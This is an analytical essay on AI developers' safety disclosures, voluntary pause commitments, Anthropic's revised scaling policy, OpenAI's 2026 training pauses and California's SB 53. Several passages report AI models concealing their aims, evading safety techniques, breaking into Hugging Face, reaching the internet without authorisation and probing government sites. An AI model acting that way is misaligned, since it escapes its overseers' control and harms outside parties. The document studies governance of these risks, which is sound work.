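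The resignations seem to have reached the public more effectively than the companies' documents did. Anthropic published its risk report in August, but Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* describes how fears about AI spread far beyond the industry in the week that Coxon quit and a colleague put the odds of human extinction above 10%. A resignation is easier to follow than a long report, and a warning is harder to dismiss as marketing when the person making it has given up a job.

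### Critics

Critics have used Anthropic's own warnings against it. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the non-profit Center for AI Safety and its allies published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using its safety image to attract investors and staff while weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it, and conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

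Critics accuse Anthropic of contradicting itself, drawing largely on its own statements. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports the Center for AI Safety's complaint that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. A rival that built the same systems but published no warnings could avoid this criticism. The organisers acknowledge that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, but they single it out because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company".

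The signatories object to how Anthropic uses its reputation, and to promises they believe it has weakened, rather than to its candour. A company could publish the same warnings without using them to recruit staff and win over investors, but in practice the two are hard to separate because the warnings helped create the reputation. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) mainly criticises the gap between the company's image and its conduct, which would not exist at a company that warned that a technology was dangerous and then stopped building it.

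The accusation of inconsistency also explains how such a varied group could agree. The signatories include founders of PauseAI and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. The PauseAI founders presumably think Anthropic's warnings are right and its conduct wrong, while Verdon may well think the reverse. Some signatories, such as xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, also have competing interests.

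Thomas Wolf also signed, four months after thanking OpenAI. The two positions are consistent, because OpenAI had given his company specific information it could use, and he was now objecting to how another company uses general warnings. Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, who lead the Future of Life Institute, signed too, although the institute's reviewers had ranked Anthropic first that summer. Anthropic's grade was only a C+, so it can be the best of the developers and still be unsafe in the signatories' view.

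Zvi Mowshowitz's reaction shows why it helps to distinguish trust in a company's honesty from confidence in its safety. He praised the openness of the August risk report but became slightly less sure that the risk was low. He was harsher about what the company told investors in October. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated alignment mostly as a routine problem, and was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" to sound like a normal business.

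Candid companies can also look worse because they give other people more to record. The OECD's database classifies Anthropic's August risk report as an "AI Hazard". The AI-generated entry, *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report*, gives safety concerns as the reason Anthropic would not release Model 2, although the company had called the model an exploratory version. A developer that keeps such a model secret gets no entry, so comparing companies by their number of entries penalises disclosure.

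### Investors

Anthropic described its risks to investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that American companies file before they first sell shares to the public. It became public on 26 October. Risk factors fill 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 pages in SpaceX's filing, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counts 69,800 words, against 15,600 for Meta. It also counts 50,400 for the quantum computing company Quantinuum, so length is a poor measure of danger.

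In its S-1, Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that some of its own people share this concern (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Its models write a growing share of its code and do some of its safety research, so a misaligned model could corrupt that work. The models have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their aims, and Anthropic's ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". The whole insurance industry might not have enough money to cover the worst accidents.

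These warnings are still vaguer than what the company's leaders say elsewhere. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. That helps explain why a business reporter found the filing extraordinary while Mowshowitz found it too mild.

According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, Anthropic also told investors that its public positions on safety and regulation could bring "political backlash", including investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts. It expects to continue its advocacy anyway. But its worst dispute with Washington began when it refused to allow certain military and surveillance uses of its models, so little of the backlash can be attributed to admitting risk.

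Anthropic's shares moved a great deal after trading began on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026) gives the first day's prices, and AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) gives the later ones.

| Date | Share price | Compared with the $83 offer price |
|---|---|---|
| First trade, 19 November | $111.50 | +34% |
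| First close, 19 November | $97.17 | +17% |
| Low in the following week | $73.85 | −11% |
| Close, 30 November | $106.45 | +28% |

The share prices are not evidence that investors forgave the warnings, let alone rewarded them. Buyers could read the risk factors for more than three weeks before the first trade, so the $83 offer price should already have reflected them. The shares then rose 44% from their low to their close on 30 November, though the October warnings had not changed.

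Analysts measure a disclosure's effect on a share price by comparing the price just before and just after it, then subtracting the movement of the wider market. Anthropic had no publicly traded shares on 26 October. Prediction markets did offer bets on its value, and Mowshowitz attributes a fall of about 4% in those markets to news of slower revenue growth. Even with a good price series, no one could tell whether news of the company's finances, ownership or risks had moved the price, because the filing revealed all three at once.

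There was also bad news elsewhere in the market. The Nasdaq Composite index fell 2.3% on the first day of trading, and American indexes reached seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) also mentions a scandal at the chip company Nvidia and worries about how much debt the AI industry was taking on.

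A warning about AI can also push the price both up and down. An investor who reads that Claude might outgrow Anthropic's control learns that the company could face a disaster, but also that it believes its product will be immensely powerful. Ortutay writes that this combination of risk and potential is, in some ways, Anthropic's main selling point. If the two effects cancel out, the price does not move even though investors took the warning seriously.

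Share prices are especially uninformative about the risk of extinction. Suppose a share will be worth $100 if humanity survives and nothing if it does not, and the chance of extinction is 10%. The share's expected value is $90, but an investor who kept the money in a bank instead would also lose it if everyone died. The choice between them matters only if humanity survives and the share is worth $100, so the price can stay near $100 however frankly the company describes the danger. The risk of a smaller disaster that ruined Anthropic and spared everyone else should lower the price, because investors could avoid that loss by owning something else.

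### The event and its disclosure

When a company reports an accident and its reputation suffers, part of the damage comes from the accident and part from reporting it. Separating the two requires knowing what would have happened if the company had stayed silent. Suppose it would lose 10 units of goodwill by reporting an incident itself, and 15 if somebody else exposed it. If the chance of exposure is q, staying silent loses 15q units on average, so reporting does less damage whenever q is above two thirds.

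OpenAI was probably well above that threshold. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and had logs of more than 17,000 events in the attack. If the chance of exposure was 90%, OpenAI's expected loss from silence was 13.5 units, and it was better off disclosing. Anthropic's victims had noticed nothing. If its chance of exposure was 10%, its expected loss from silence was 1.5 units, so a purely selfish company would have said nothing.

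Anthropic's decision therefore looks like better evidence of a commitment to openness, but two things weaken that evidence. OpenAI's announcement had started people looking for similar incidents, which made exposure more likely. It had probably also made a second disclosure less damaging, since Anthropic could compare itself favourably with a rival. If disclosure did Anthropic only 3 units of harm, it would be in the company's interest whenever the chance of exposure was above 20%. All these numbers are invented, and the events of 2026 cannot provide real ones because nobody observed what would have happened to a company that kept quiet.

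An experiment could test how disclosing an incident affects trust in a company. Researchers might randomly assign people to read that the company had reported an incident itself, that a journalist had exposed the same incident, or nothing about any incident. Suppose average trust in the three groups was 50, 40 and 70 points, respectively. Trust would then be 10 points higher after disclosure than after exposure, but 20 points lower than if the incident had stayed secret. The same results could therefore be reported as evidence that honesty builds trust or that it reduces it.

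The second comparison matters because secrets often stay secret. In Jin, Luca and Martin's laboratory game, players who withheld information often went unpunished, although the game tested reactions to missing information, not to a company's admission that its product had failed.

A fall in trust can be warranted. People who learn that a company missed warning signs for weeks have good reason to rely less on its monitoring, and a disclosure that left their trust unchanged would have failed to inform them. The loss of trust discourages candour when people trust the company that reported a problem less but continue to trust a competitor that has the same problem and has said nothing.

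## Can a developer bind itself to safety conditions?

A company gives up more by stopping work over a safety problem than by only reporting it, and it will be most tempted to continue when it has a valuable product ready. A binding commitment is meant to settle the decision before then, by making it worse for the company to continue than to stop.

A binding safety promise needs a clear trigger, so that two people with the same facts would agree on whether the time to stop has come. Outsiders have to be able to see a breach, and a breach has to have consequences for the company. The promise must also be hard for the company to amend once it becomes burdensome.

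The invoice agent's contracts could meet all these conditions. The outside auditor's count is a clear trigger, and customers would notice if money kept leaving their accounts after that trigger. The fixed daily payments make a breach expensive, and the company could change the terms only if the customer signed.

Let G be what a company gains by carrying on after it promised to stop, C the cost if outsiders catch it, and p the chance that they do. Breaking the promise costs pC on average. But the company can also amend the promise, at a cost A in legal work, delay and bad press, and then carry on without breaking anything. It will take the cheaper way out, so the promise holds only if:

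G < the smaller of pC and A

Suppose a company would gain $1 million by operating for another month in breach of a safety promise, with a 90% chance of being caught and fined $5 million. The breach would cost it $4.5 million in penalties on average, which should deter it. But if the company can amend the promise for $50,000, it can keep operating without risking the penalties. AI developers have so far escaped their safety promises mostly by amending them.

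### From press statement to regulator

| Device | Who can enforce it | Who has to agree to a change |
|---|---|---|
| Press statement | Nobody, apart from public opinion | The speaker |
| Published policy | Nobody, unless a statute such as California's SB 53 applies | Usually the company's own board |
| Approval by a board or trust | Directors or trustees | The board, sometimes the shareholders |
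| Contract | The other party, in court | Both parties |
| Agreement with a regulator | The regulator | The regulator, or the company after notifying it |

A chief executive can promise to stop without defining the conditions for stopping. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) wrote that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Only Anthropic knows what it believes, so outsiders could never show that it had broken this promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts his optimism more than he argues for it, which matters because the promise depends on that optimism.

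The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is slightly stronger, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it together. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump called it "morally binding" when they signed it on 29 September 2026. In the one-page text, the companies endorse "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. The accord is voluntary, and Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

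Companies keep weak promises when doing so is easy. Amodei had promised in the autumn to bring outside evaluators into Anthropic, and by the end of November staff from METR, SecureBio and Accenture had "employee-like access" to its models, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

A published policy is more precise and leaves a record that critics can check, but the company that wrote it can usually rewrite it. Requiring approval by a separate body makes this harder. The best-known example is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of its board. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the trustees can also demand an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers.

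The trustees cannot veto changes to the policy, however. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Trust. Anthropic has to publish a new version only by the day it takes effect, so the public gets no notice period in which to object. Under the arrangement Anthropic announced in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Trustees who disagreed with an amendment to the policy could still replace directors, but that is a drastic response to a dispute about wording.

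A contract gives the customers who sign it the right to sue if the developer breaks a safety condition. This suits the invoice agent, because those customers are the people who would lose money. It works less well for dangers to the public. If an agent endangers bystanders but is profitable for both the developer and its customer, the two can agree to waive the condition without the bystanders' consent.

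Regulators can act for bystanders. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and it needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object. Under the terms, a safety committee of the OpenAI non-profit can halt a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety questions, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before significant changes to its governance.

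These terms would be hard for OpenAI to escape, but nothing in them requires the committee to halt a release. The committee may halt one, but it could also approve every release without violating the terms. A precise policy can therefore constrain a company more than a vague agreement with a state, so the order of the table is only a rough guide.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy described AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. Anthropic committed to pause if a model reached the next level before the safeguards were ready. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. They note that laws in California, New York and the European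 Union also build on these frameworks.

Anthropic's promise always had an exception. In the 2023 version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent global catastrophe. In the second version, of October 2024, it could do so if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then make the case for regulation to the US government.

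Anthropic's own record of changes shows that it loosened other parts too. In 2023, a model that could copy itself and survive on the internet would have automatically required stricter safeguards. From October 2024, this ability would instead prompt further tests and faster preparation of those safeguards. Anthropic also replaced tests specified in advance with a general argument that a model was far enough from the threshold. In March 2025, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below.

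On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its third safety level, ASL-3, so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Later that month, it announced that the ASL-3 protections were in place. The company argued that the relevant threats did not require protection against such insiders, and it may have been right. Still, the order of events shows that a company can meet a safety condition partly by changing it.

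Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, no longer contained the promise to pause. Anthropic released four more versions by July, so five of the policy's nine versions appeared in less than five months. In early December, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current.

### The argument from collective action

Anthropic made the change mainly because it saw the risk from AI as depending on every developer. If one company pauses while others carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company loses its chance to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

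A simple example shows when the argument works. Two developers, A and B, each choose whether to delay a model for safety work or rush it out. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B delays | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A delays** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A rushes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both developers would rather delay together than rush together. But each does better by rushing, whatever the other does, so without a promise both rush and each receives a payoff of 1.

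If A promises to delay unconditionally and everyone believes it, B gets 3 by delaying and 4 by rushing, so B rushes and A gets nothing. Anthropic makes this argument against its old promise. If A instead promises to delay only if B does, B gets 3 by delaying and 1 by rushing, so both delay.

The conditional promise depends on A being able to see what B is doing. Let q be the chance that A would mistake a rush by B for a delay. If B rushes, it gets 4 with probability q and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 3q. This exceeds the 3 that B gets from delaying when q is above two thirds. If A would miss a rush half the time, B expects 2.5 from rushing, so it delays. If A would miss it 80% of the time, B expects 3.4 and rushes.

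A can also make the opposite mistake. Let r be the chance that B honestly delays but A believes that B is rushing, and so rushes itself. An honest B then gets 3 with probability 1 − r and nothing otherwise. B prefers to delay only if 3(1 − r) is greater than 1 + 3q, which simplifies to:

q + r < 2/3

Failing to recognise a careful rival therefore does as much harm as failing to catch a careless one. Both mistakes are likely in AI because so much of the work happens inside companies. Outsiders heard about Anthropic's unreleased Model 2, for example, only because Anthropic reported it.

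The example also assumes that B would rather see both companies delay than both rush. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, doubts this is true of every company. He believes some firms not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. If B is catching up fast and values a race at 3.5 instead of 1, A's threat to rush does not deter it, and no promise by A will make it delay. Only somebody with power over B, such as a government, could make it delay.

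### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic now makes three commitments that depend on what its competitors do. Two apply only to models it calls "highly capable." A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI-driven research is doubling the pace of progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
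| There is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall safety, and to delay until it does |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a clearly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Anthropic does not promise to delay if it is level with a careless competitor, which is the case people worry about most. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations outside the table, but does not commit to doing so.

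The standard of proof matters as much as the promises. Suppose Anthropic has four careful competitors and an 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each. If these chances are independent, it will have evidence about all four only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). In the other 59% of cases, the promise to match them does not apply, even though all four are careful.

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards, which it could lower if competitors were careless. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. When the evidence is unclear, as it usually is, Anthropic is now less likely to delay alone and more likely to race alongside everyone else.

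Other developers have competitor clauses too. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, lets the company lower its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the change, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's.

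These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's old exception, but they still let OpenAI weaken its safeguards considerably. If safeguards were rated from 0 to 10 and a rival released a model rated 3, OpenAI could drop from 8 to 4 and remain more protective than the rival. The main limit would then be the condition about severe harm, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind recommends some measures for the whole industry, and it may make its own adoption of them depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones. If every company waits for the others, none will adopt the measures first. These conditions would be more useful if each company stated what evidence would convince it that a competitor had adopted a measure, because the competitor would then know what to publish.

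### Did Anthropic break its word?

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky goes beyond the argument about competitors in his defence. Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, writes that a voluntary pause was never a core goal. He says the main goals were to push companies to work urgently on safeguards, try out practices that laws could later require, and build agreement about the risks.

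Karnofsky thinks the old policy achieved some of this. Many teams at Anthropic had to cooperate to make its models hard to trick into helping with biological weapons, and he believes they would not have managed it without a public goal. But the next level would have required security against state-backed hackers, possibly within two years. He saw no plausible way to achieve that without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the company's models so severely that the effect would be similar.

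The staff who assessed the models knew that they could do the company great damage by declaring that a model had crossed the threshold, and Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it had not. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

He also describes a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that the risk is low but cannot persuade anyone else that it is high. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects that a company that paused alone in the grey zone would look alarmist and help its competitors raise money.

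These are good reasons to doubt a promise to pause for years. The argument about pressure is a weaker reason to drop the promise altogether, because the pressure arose from Anthropic deciding for itself whether the trigger had been met. An outside body could decide that instead, and the promise could stay in place. Karnofsky would probably reply that no suitable body exists and that outsiders would face the same unclear evidence. These are serious difficulties, but the lack of a suitable body is also a reason to build one.

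Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but became more positive. They consider three options for Anthropic. It could have kept the promise and paused, which Anthropic says would have left it unable to do safety research. It could have kept the promise and used the exception when the time came, which would have tempted it to play down the extra risk. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last option because they think being honest about constraints is better than making commitments that a company won't follow.

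They still think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Deploying such models under the old policy would have drawn intense scrutiny, and they doubt that a report in which Anthropic concedes high risk would have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the additional transparency. In their view, Anthropic could reasonably have made more unconditional commitments, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before it deploys the most capable models.

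Some critics accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise. The company can answer that the exception was public and that it had always reserved the right to revise the policy. It also kept its existing safeguards. But Anthropic helped create the impression that the promise was firm. As Williams and Freund point out, it had presented the policy as a promise to neither build nor release a potentially catastrophic model until its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Karnofsky accepts that the company is responsible for the impression it gave.

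Anthropic therefore amended its promise rather than breaching it, but people who joined or trusted the company because of the promise lost much the same thing as they would have in a breach. Karnofsky began pushing for the amendment in February 2025, and it took a year of internal argument and lost the company some trust. Both were real burdens, but small compared with a pause that might last for years, so the old promise was never likely to hold if keeping it meant pausing.

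### Goals in place of conditions

In place of the promise, Anthropic publishes risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals that the company calls "ambitious but achievable". The goals are "not hard commitments". If Anthropic misses one, it has to say so publicly. Karnofsky expects embarrassment and poor performance reviews to be enough to make staff take the goals seriously.

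Anthropic has met at least one of these goals early. It had planned to build, by January 2027, an internal method for defeating its own biological and chemical weapons filters that was at least as effective as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties that ran from April to September. The goal had a deadline and a test, which is more than many safety promises have, but Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the goal.

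A goal of this kind can make a company work harder on safety, but it cannot make the company stop, because missing the date has no consequences for Anthropic's models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes a newer goal, which is to write a policy framework on how fast AI development should proceed. The framework could lead to conditions for stopping, but the goal only requires Anthropic to write it.

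### Have companies kept their voluntary pledges?

The most detailed study of the promises AI companies made at the White House in 2023 is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025). They scored 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed about its conduct. OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average was 53%. The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

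The scores are a fair measure of how binding the pledges were, because a promise that nobody outside the company can check does little to bind it. However, a low score does not prove that a company broke its word, since a company may have excellent security and choose not to describe it.

At the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, companies pledged to publish safety frameworks, and most did. Outsiders could easily check whether a framework existed, but its quality was harder to judge. The median score SaferAI gave the frameworks was only 18%.

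The Seoul signatories, including Anthropic, also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. Anthropic's decision to remove the pause from its own policy fits badly with that pledge, but a breach would be hard to show because each company chooses its thresholds and can change them.

### OpenAI's pauses

Karnofsky wrote in February that he did not expect any frontier company to pause or slow down significantly because of a policy like Anthropic's. OpenAI paused twice in the following eight months, mostly for reasons other than such a policy.

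On 18 August 2026, after its models had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a two-week halt to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on a model it was preparing for deployment. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. The new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs during development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

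Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the new controls proved insufficient. A research model gained limited internet access in September, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, as it later explained in *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access and can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, an ability it would need to keep a promise to stop quickly.

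OpenAI had made one relevant promise. Its framework requires safeguards for a model that reaches the "Critical" level, even during development and regardless of release plans. This helps explain why the company restricted Astra in early August, when it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. The framework did not require either of the wider training pauses, so developers do sometimes pause without having promised to, at least for a week or two after an embarrassing incident.

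How much OpenAI gave up is uncertain. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the company was also short of computing power at the time and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A developer may give up less by pausing training when its customers need the same machines. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with competitors. That would have let OpenAI keep more of its lead, but it would have been hard to agree on and might have raised antitrust problems.

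Outsiders could barely tell when OpenAI had paused training. OpenAI dates the second pause from 20 September, but the news came out only around the 25th. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI decided to pause hours after a disclosure that Friday, and placed the first pause in July. If reporters can't tell when a company has stopped, neither can a competitor that has promised to delay "if you do".

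The condition for starting again was just as vague. OpenAI told reporters that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* stated that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company was still working on a framework for this, and the pause ended three days later.

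### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic also slowed down in November, nine months after removing its promise to pause. Amodei wrote that the decision was not a response to an incident, which makes it a better sign of willingness to stop than OpenAI's pauses. The company gave itself at least six more weeks, and longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

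Reporters disagreed on what Anthropic had delayed. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had pushed back the training of its next model. Johnson described a delayed release and limits on staff use, while *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic may have done all of this, but the measures differ in what a company gives up, because one that only delays a release can still use the model to build the next one.

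Amodei proposed a rule for that problem too, under which developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build its successor. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. The shorter period fits his view that a company cannot slow down much by itself, and auditors with access to the company's records could check whether it waited.

### What a promise would have added

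An earlier promise might have led OpenAI to pause sooner. According to its own account of the Hugging Face break-in, an internal team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission in late May, before the break-in. If a published rule had required any run with unauthorised internet access to stop until someone outside the team had reviewed it, the first stop would have come then, some 11 or 12 weeks before the pause that OpenAI announced in August.

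Such a rule would also halt many harmless runs, and Karnofsky is right that rigid promises can waste effort. But a halt of a day or two is a small sacrifice, so even modest penalties could be enough to make a developer comply. A pause of several years would require a company to give up so much that no penalty or amendment procedure has yet been able to hold a company to that promise. Developers could more credibly bind themselves to short, automatic stops, with a trigger that their own staff cannot overrule and a restart that someone else has to approve.

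## What does the law require developers to disclose?

No US federal law requires AI developers in general to report dangerous behaviour by their models before it causes concrete harm, as Merken and Scarcella explained in September 2026. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that partly fill this gap for the largest developers, and the European Union has its own rules. The three state laws require developers to choose their own risk limits, publish them and keep to them, but do not set a maximum level of risk themselves.

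California's law came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. He had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the parts of SB 1047 that the legislature left out of SB 53, including yearly outside audits, a compulsory way to shut a model down completely and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

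### Who has to comply in California

SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, applies to frontier developers, defined as companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

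Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller ones must publish basic facts about each model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the section on penalties mentions only large developers, so a smaller one that ignores these duties faces no fine under this law.

SB 53 normally does not apply to a company that builds agents on another company's model, and it does not cover most of the ways an agent can go wrong. It covers catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk that a model helps to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's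 control. At its worst estimated rate of $30,000 a day, the invoice agent would take about 91 years to lose $1 billion, and the losses would not come from a single incident.

The computing threshold is easy to apply but may miss dangerous models. A developer that learns to train more efficiently could build a model below the threshold that is as capable as those the law covers. The law therefore requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, though only the legislature can adopt them.

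### What developers have to publish

The law requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework covering ten topics, but lets the developer decide how to address each one. The framework must describe, for example, how the developer sets danger thresholds, what safeguards it applies when a model crosses one, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased model weights from theft. It must also describe how the developer manages the risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

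Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to follow its framework. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement.

If SB 53 had been in force in March 2025, and if Gemini 2.5 Pro is above the computing threshold, Google's model card would have been 22 days late. Calling the release "experimental" would probably not have exempted it. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use. The only exception is for access mainly intended to develop or evaluate the model, which hardly describes a free release to the general public. OpenAI's explanation that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model would also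 have failed if the model was above the threshold, because SB 53 defines frontier models by computing operations, not by how they compare with rivals.

Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, so the public can tell that something is missing. They must also keep the unredacted versions for five years.

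The law does not specify which tests to run. If a framework calls for two weak tests, the developer can run both, summarise them accurately and comply.

### What only the state learns

Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and the public does not see these reports. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

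Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that they choose. These summaries are the only regular official source of information about models that companies use but do not sell. Under SB 53 alone, Anthropic could have limited anything it had to report about its unreleased Model 2 to such a summary. The public learned about the model because the company's own policy calls for a published risk report.

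Both kinds of report are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027 the office must publish a yearly account of the incidents it has reviewed, with the details anonymised and combined. The law covers so few companies that the office may struggle to give useful detail without identifying the developer.

Developers also may not punish staff responsible for managing these risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

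### How a voluntary policy becomes enforceable

Before 2026, a company that broke its voluntary safety framework risked only embarrassment. SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The attorney general can sue a developer that fails to do so for up to $1 million per violation, without having to prove that anyone was hurt.

A company can still change its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material modification. Read literally, this lets a company loosen a safeguard on 1 March, release a model on 2 March and publish and explain the change on 31 March. A court might decide that the new version does not take effect until it is published. Anthropic's policy is clearer than the law on this point because it requires publication by the day a change takes effect.

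SB 53 penalizes developers for breaking a promise but does little to stop them from amending it. The fine is also small for the companies concerned. If a developer earns an extra $20 million by releasing a model a month early, it is $19 million better off even if it is certain to be fined $1 million. The total could be much higher if a court treated each day as a separate violation, but the law does not specify how to count violations.

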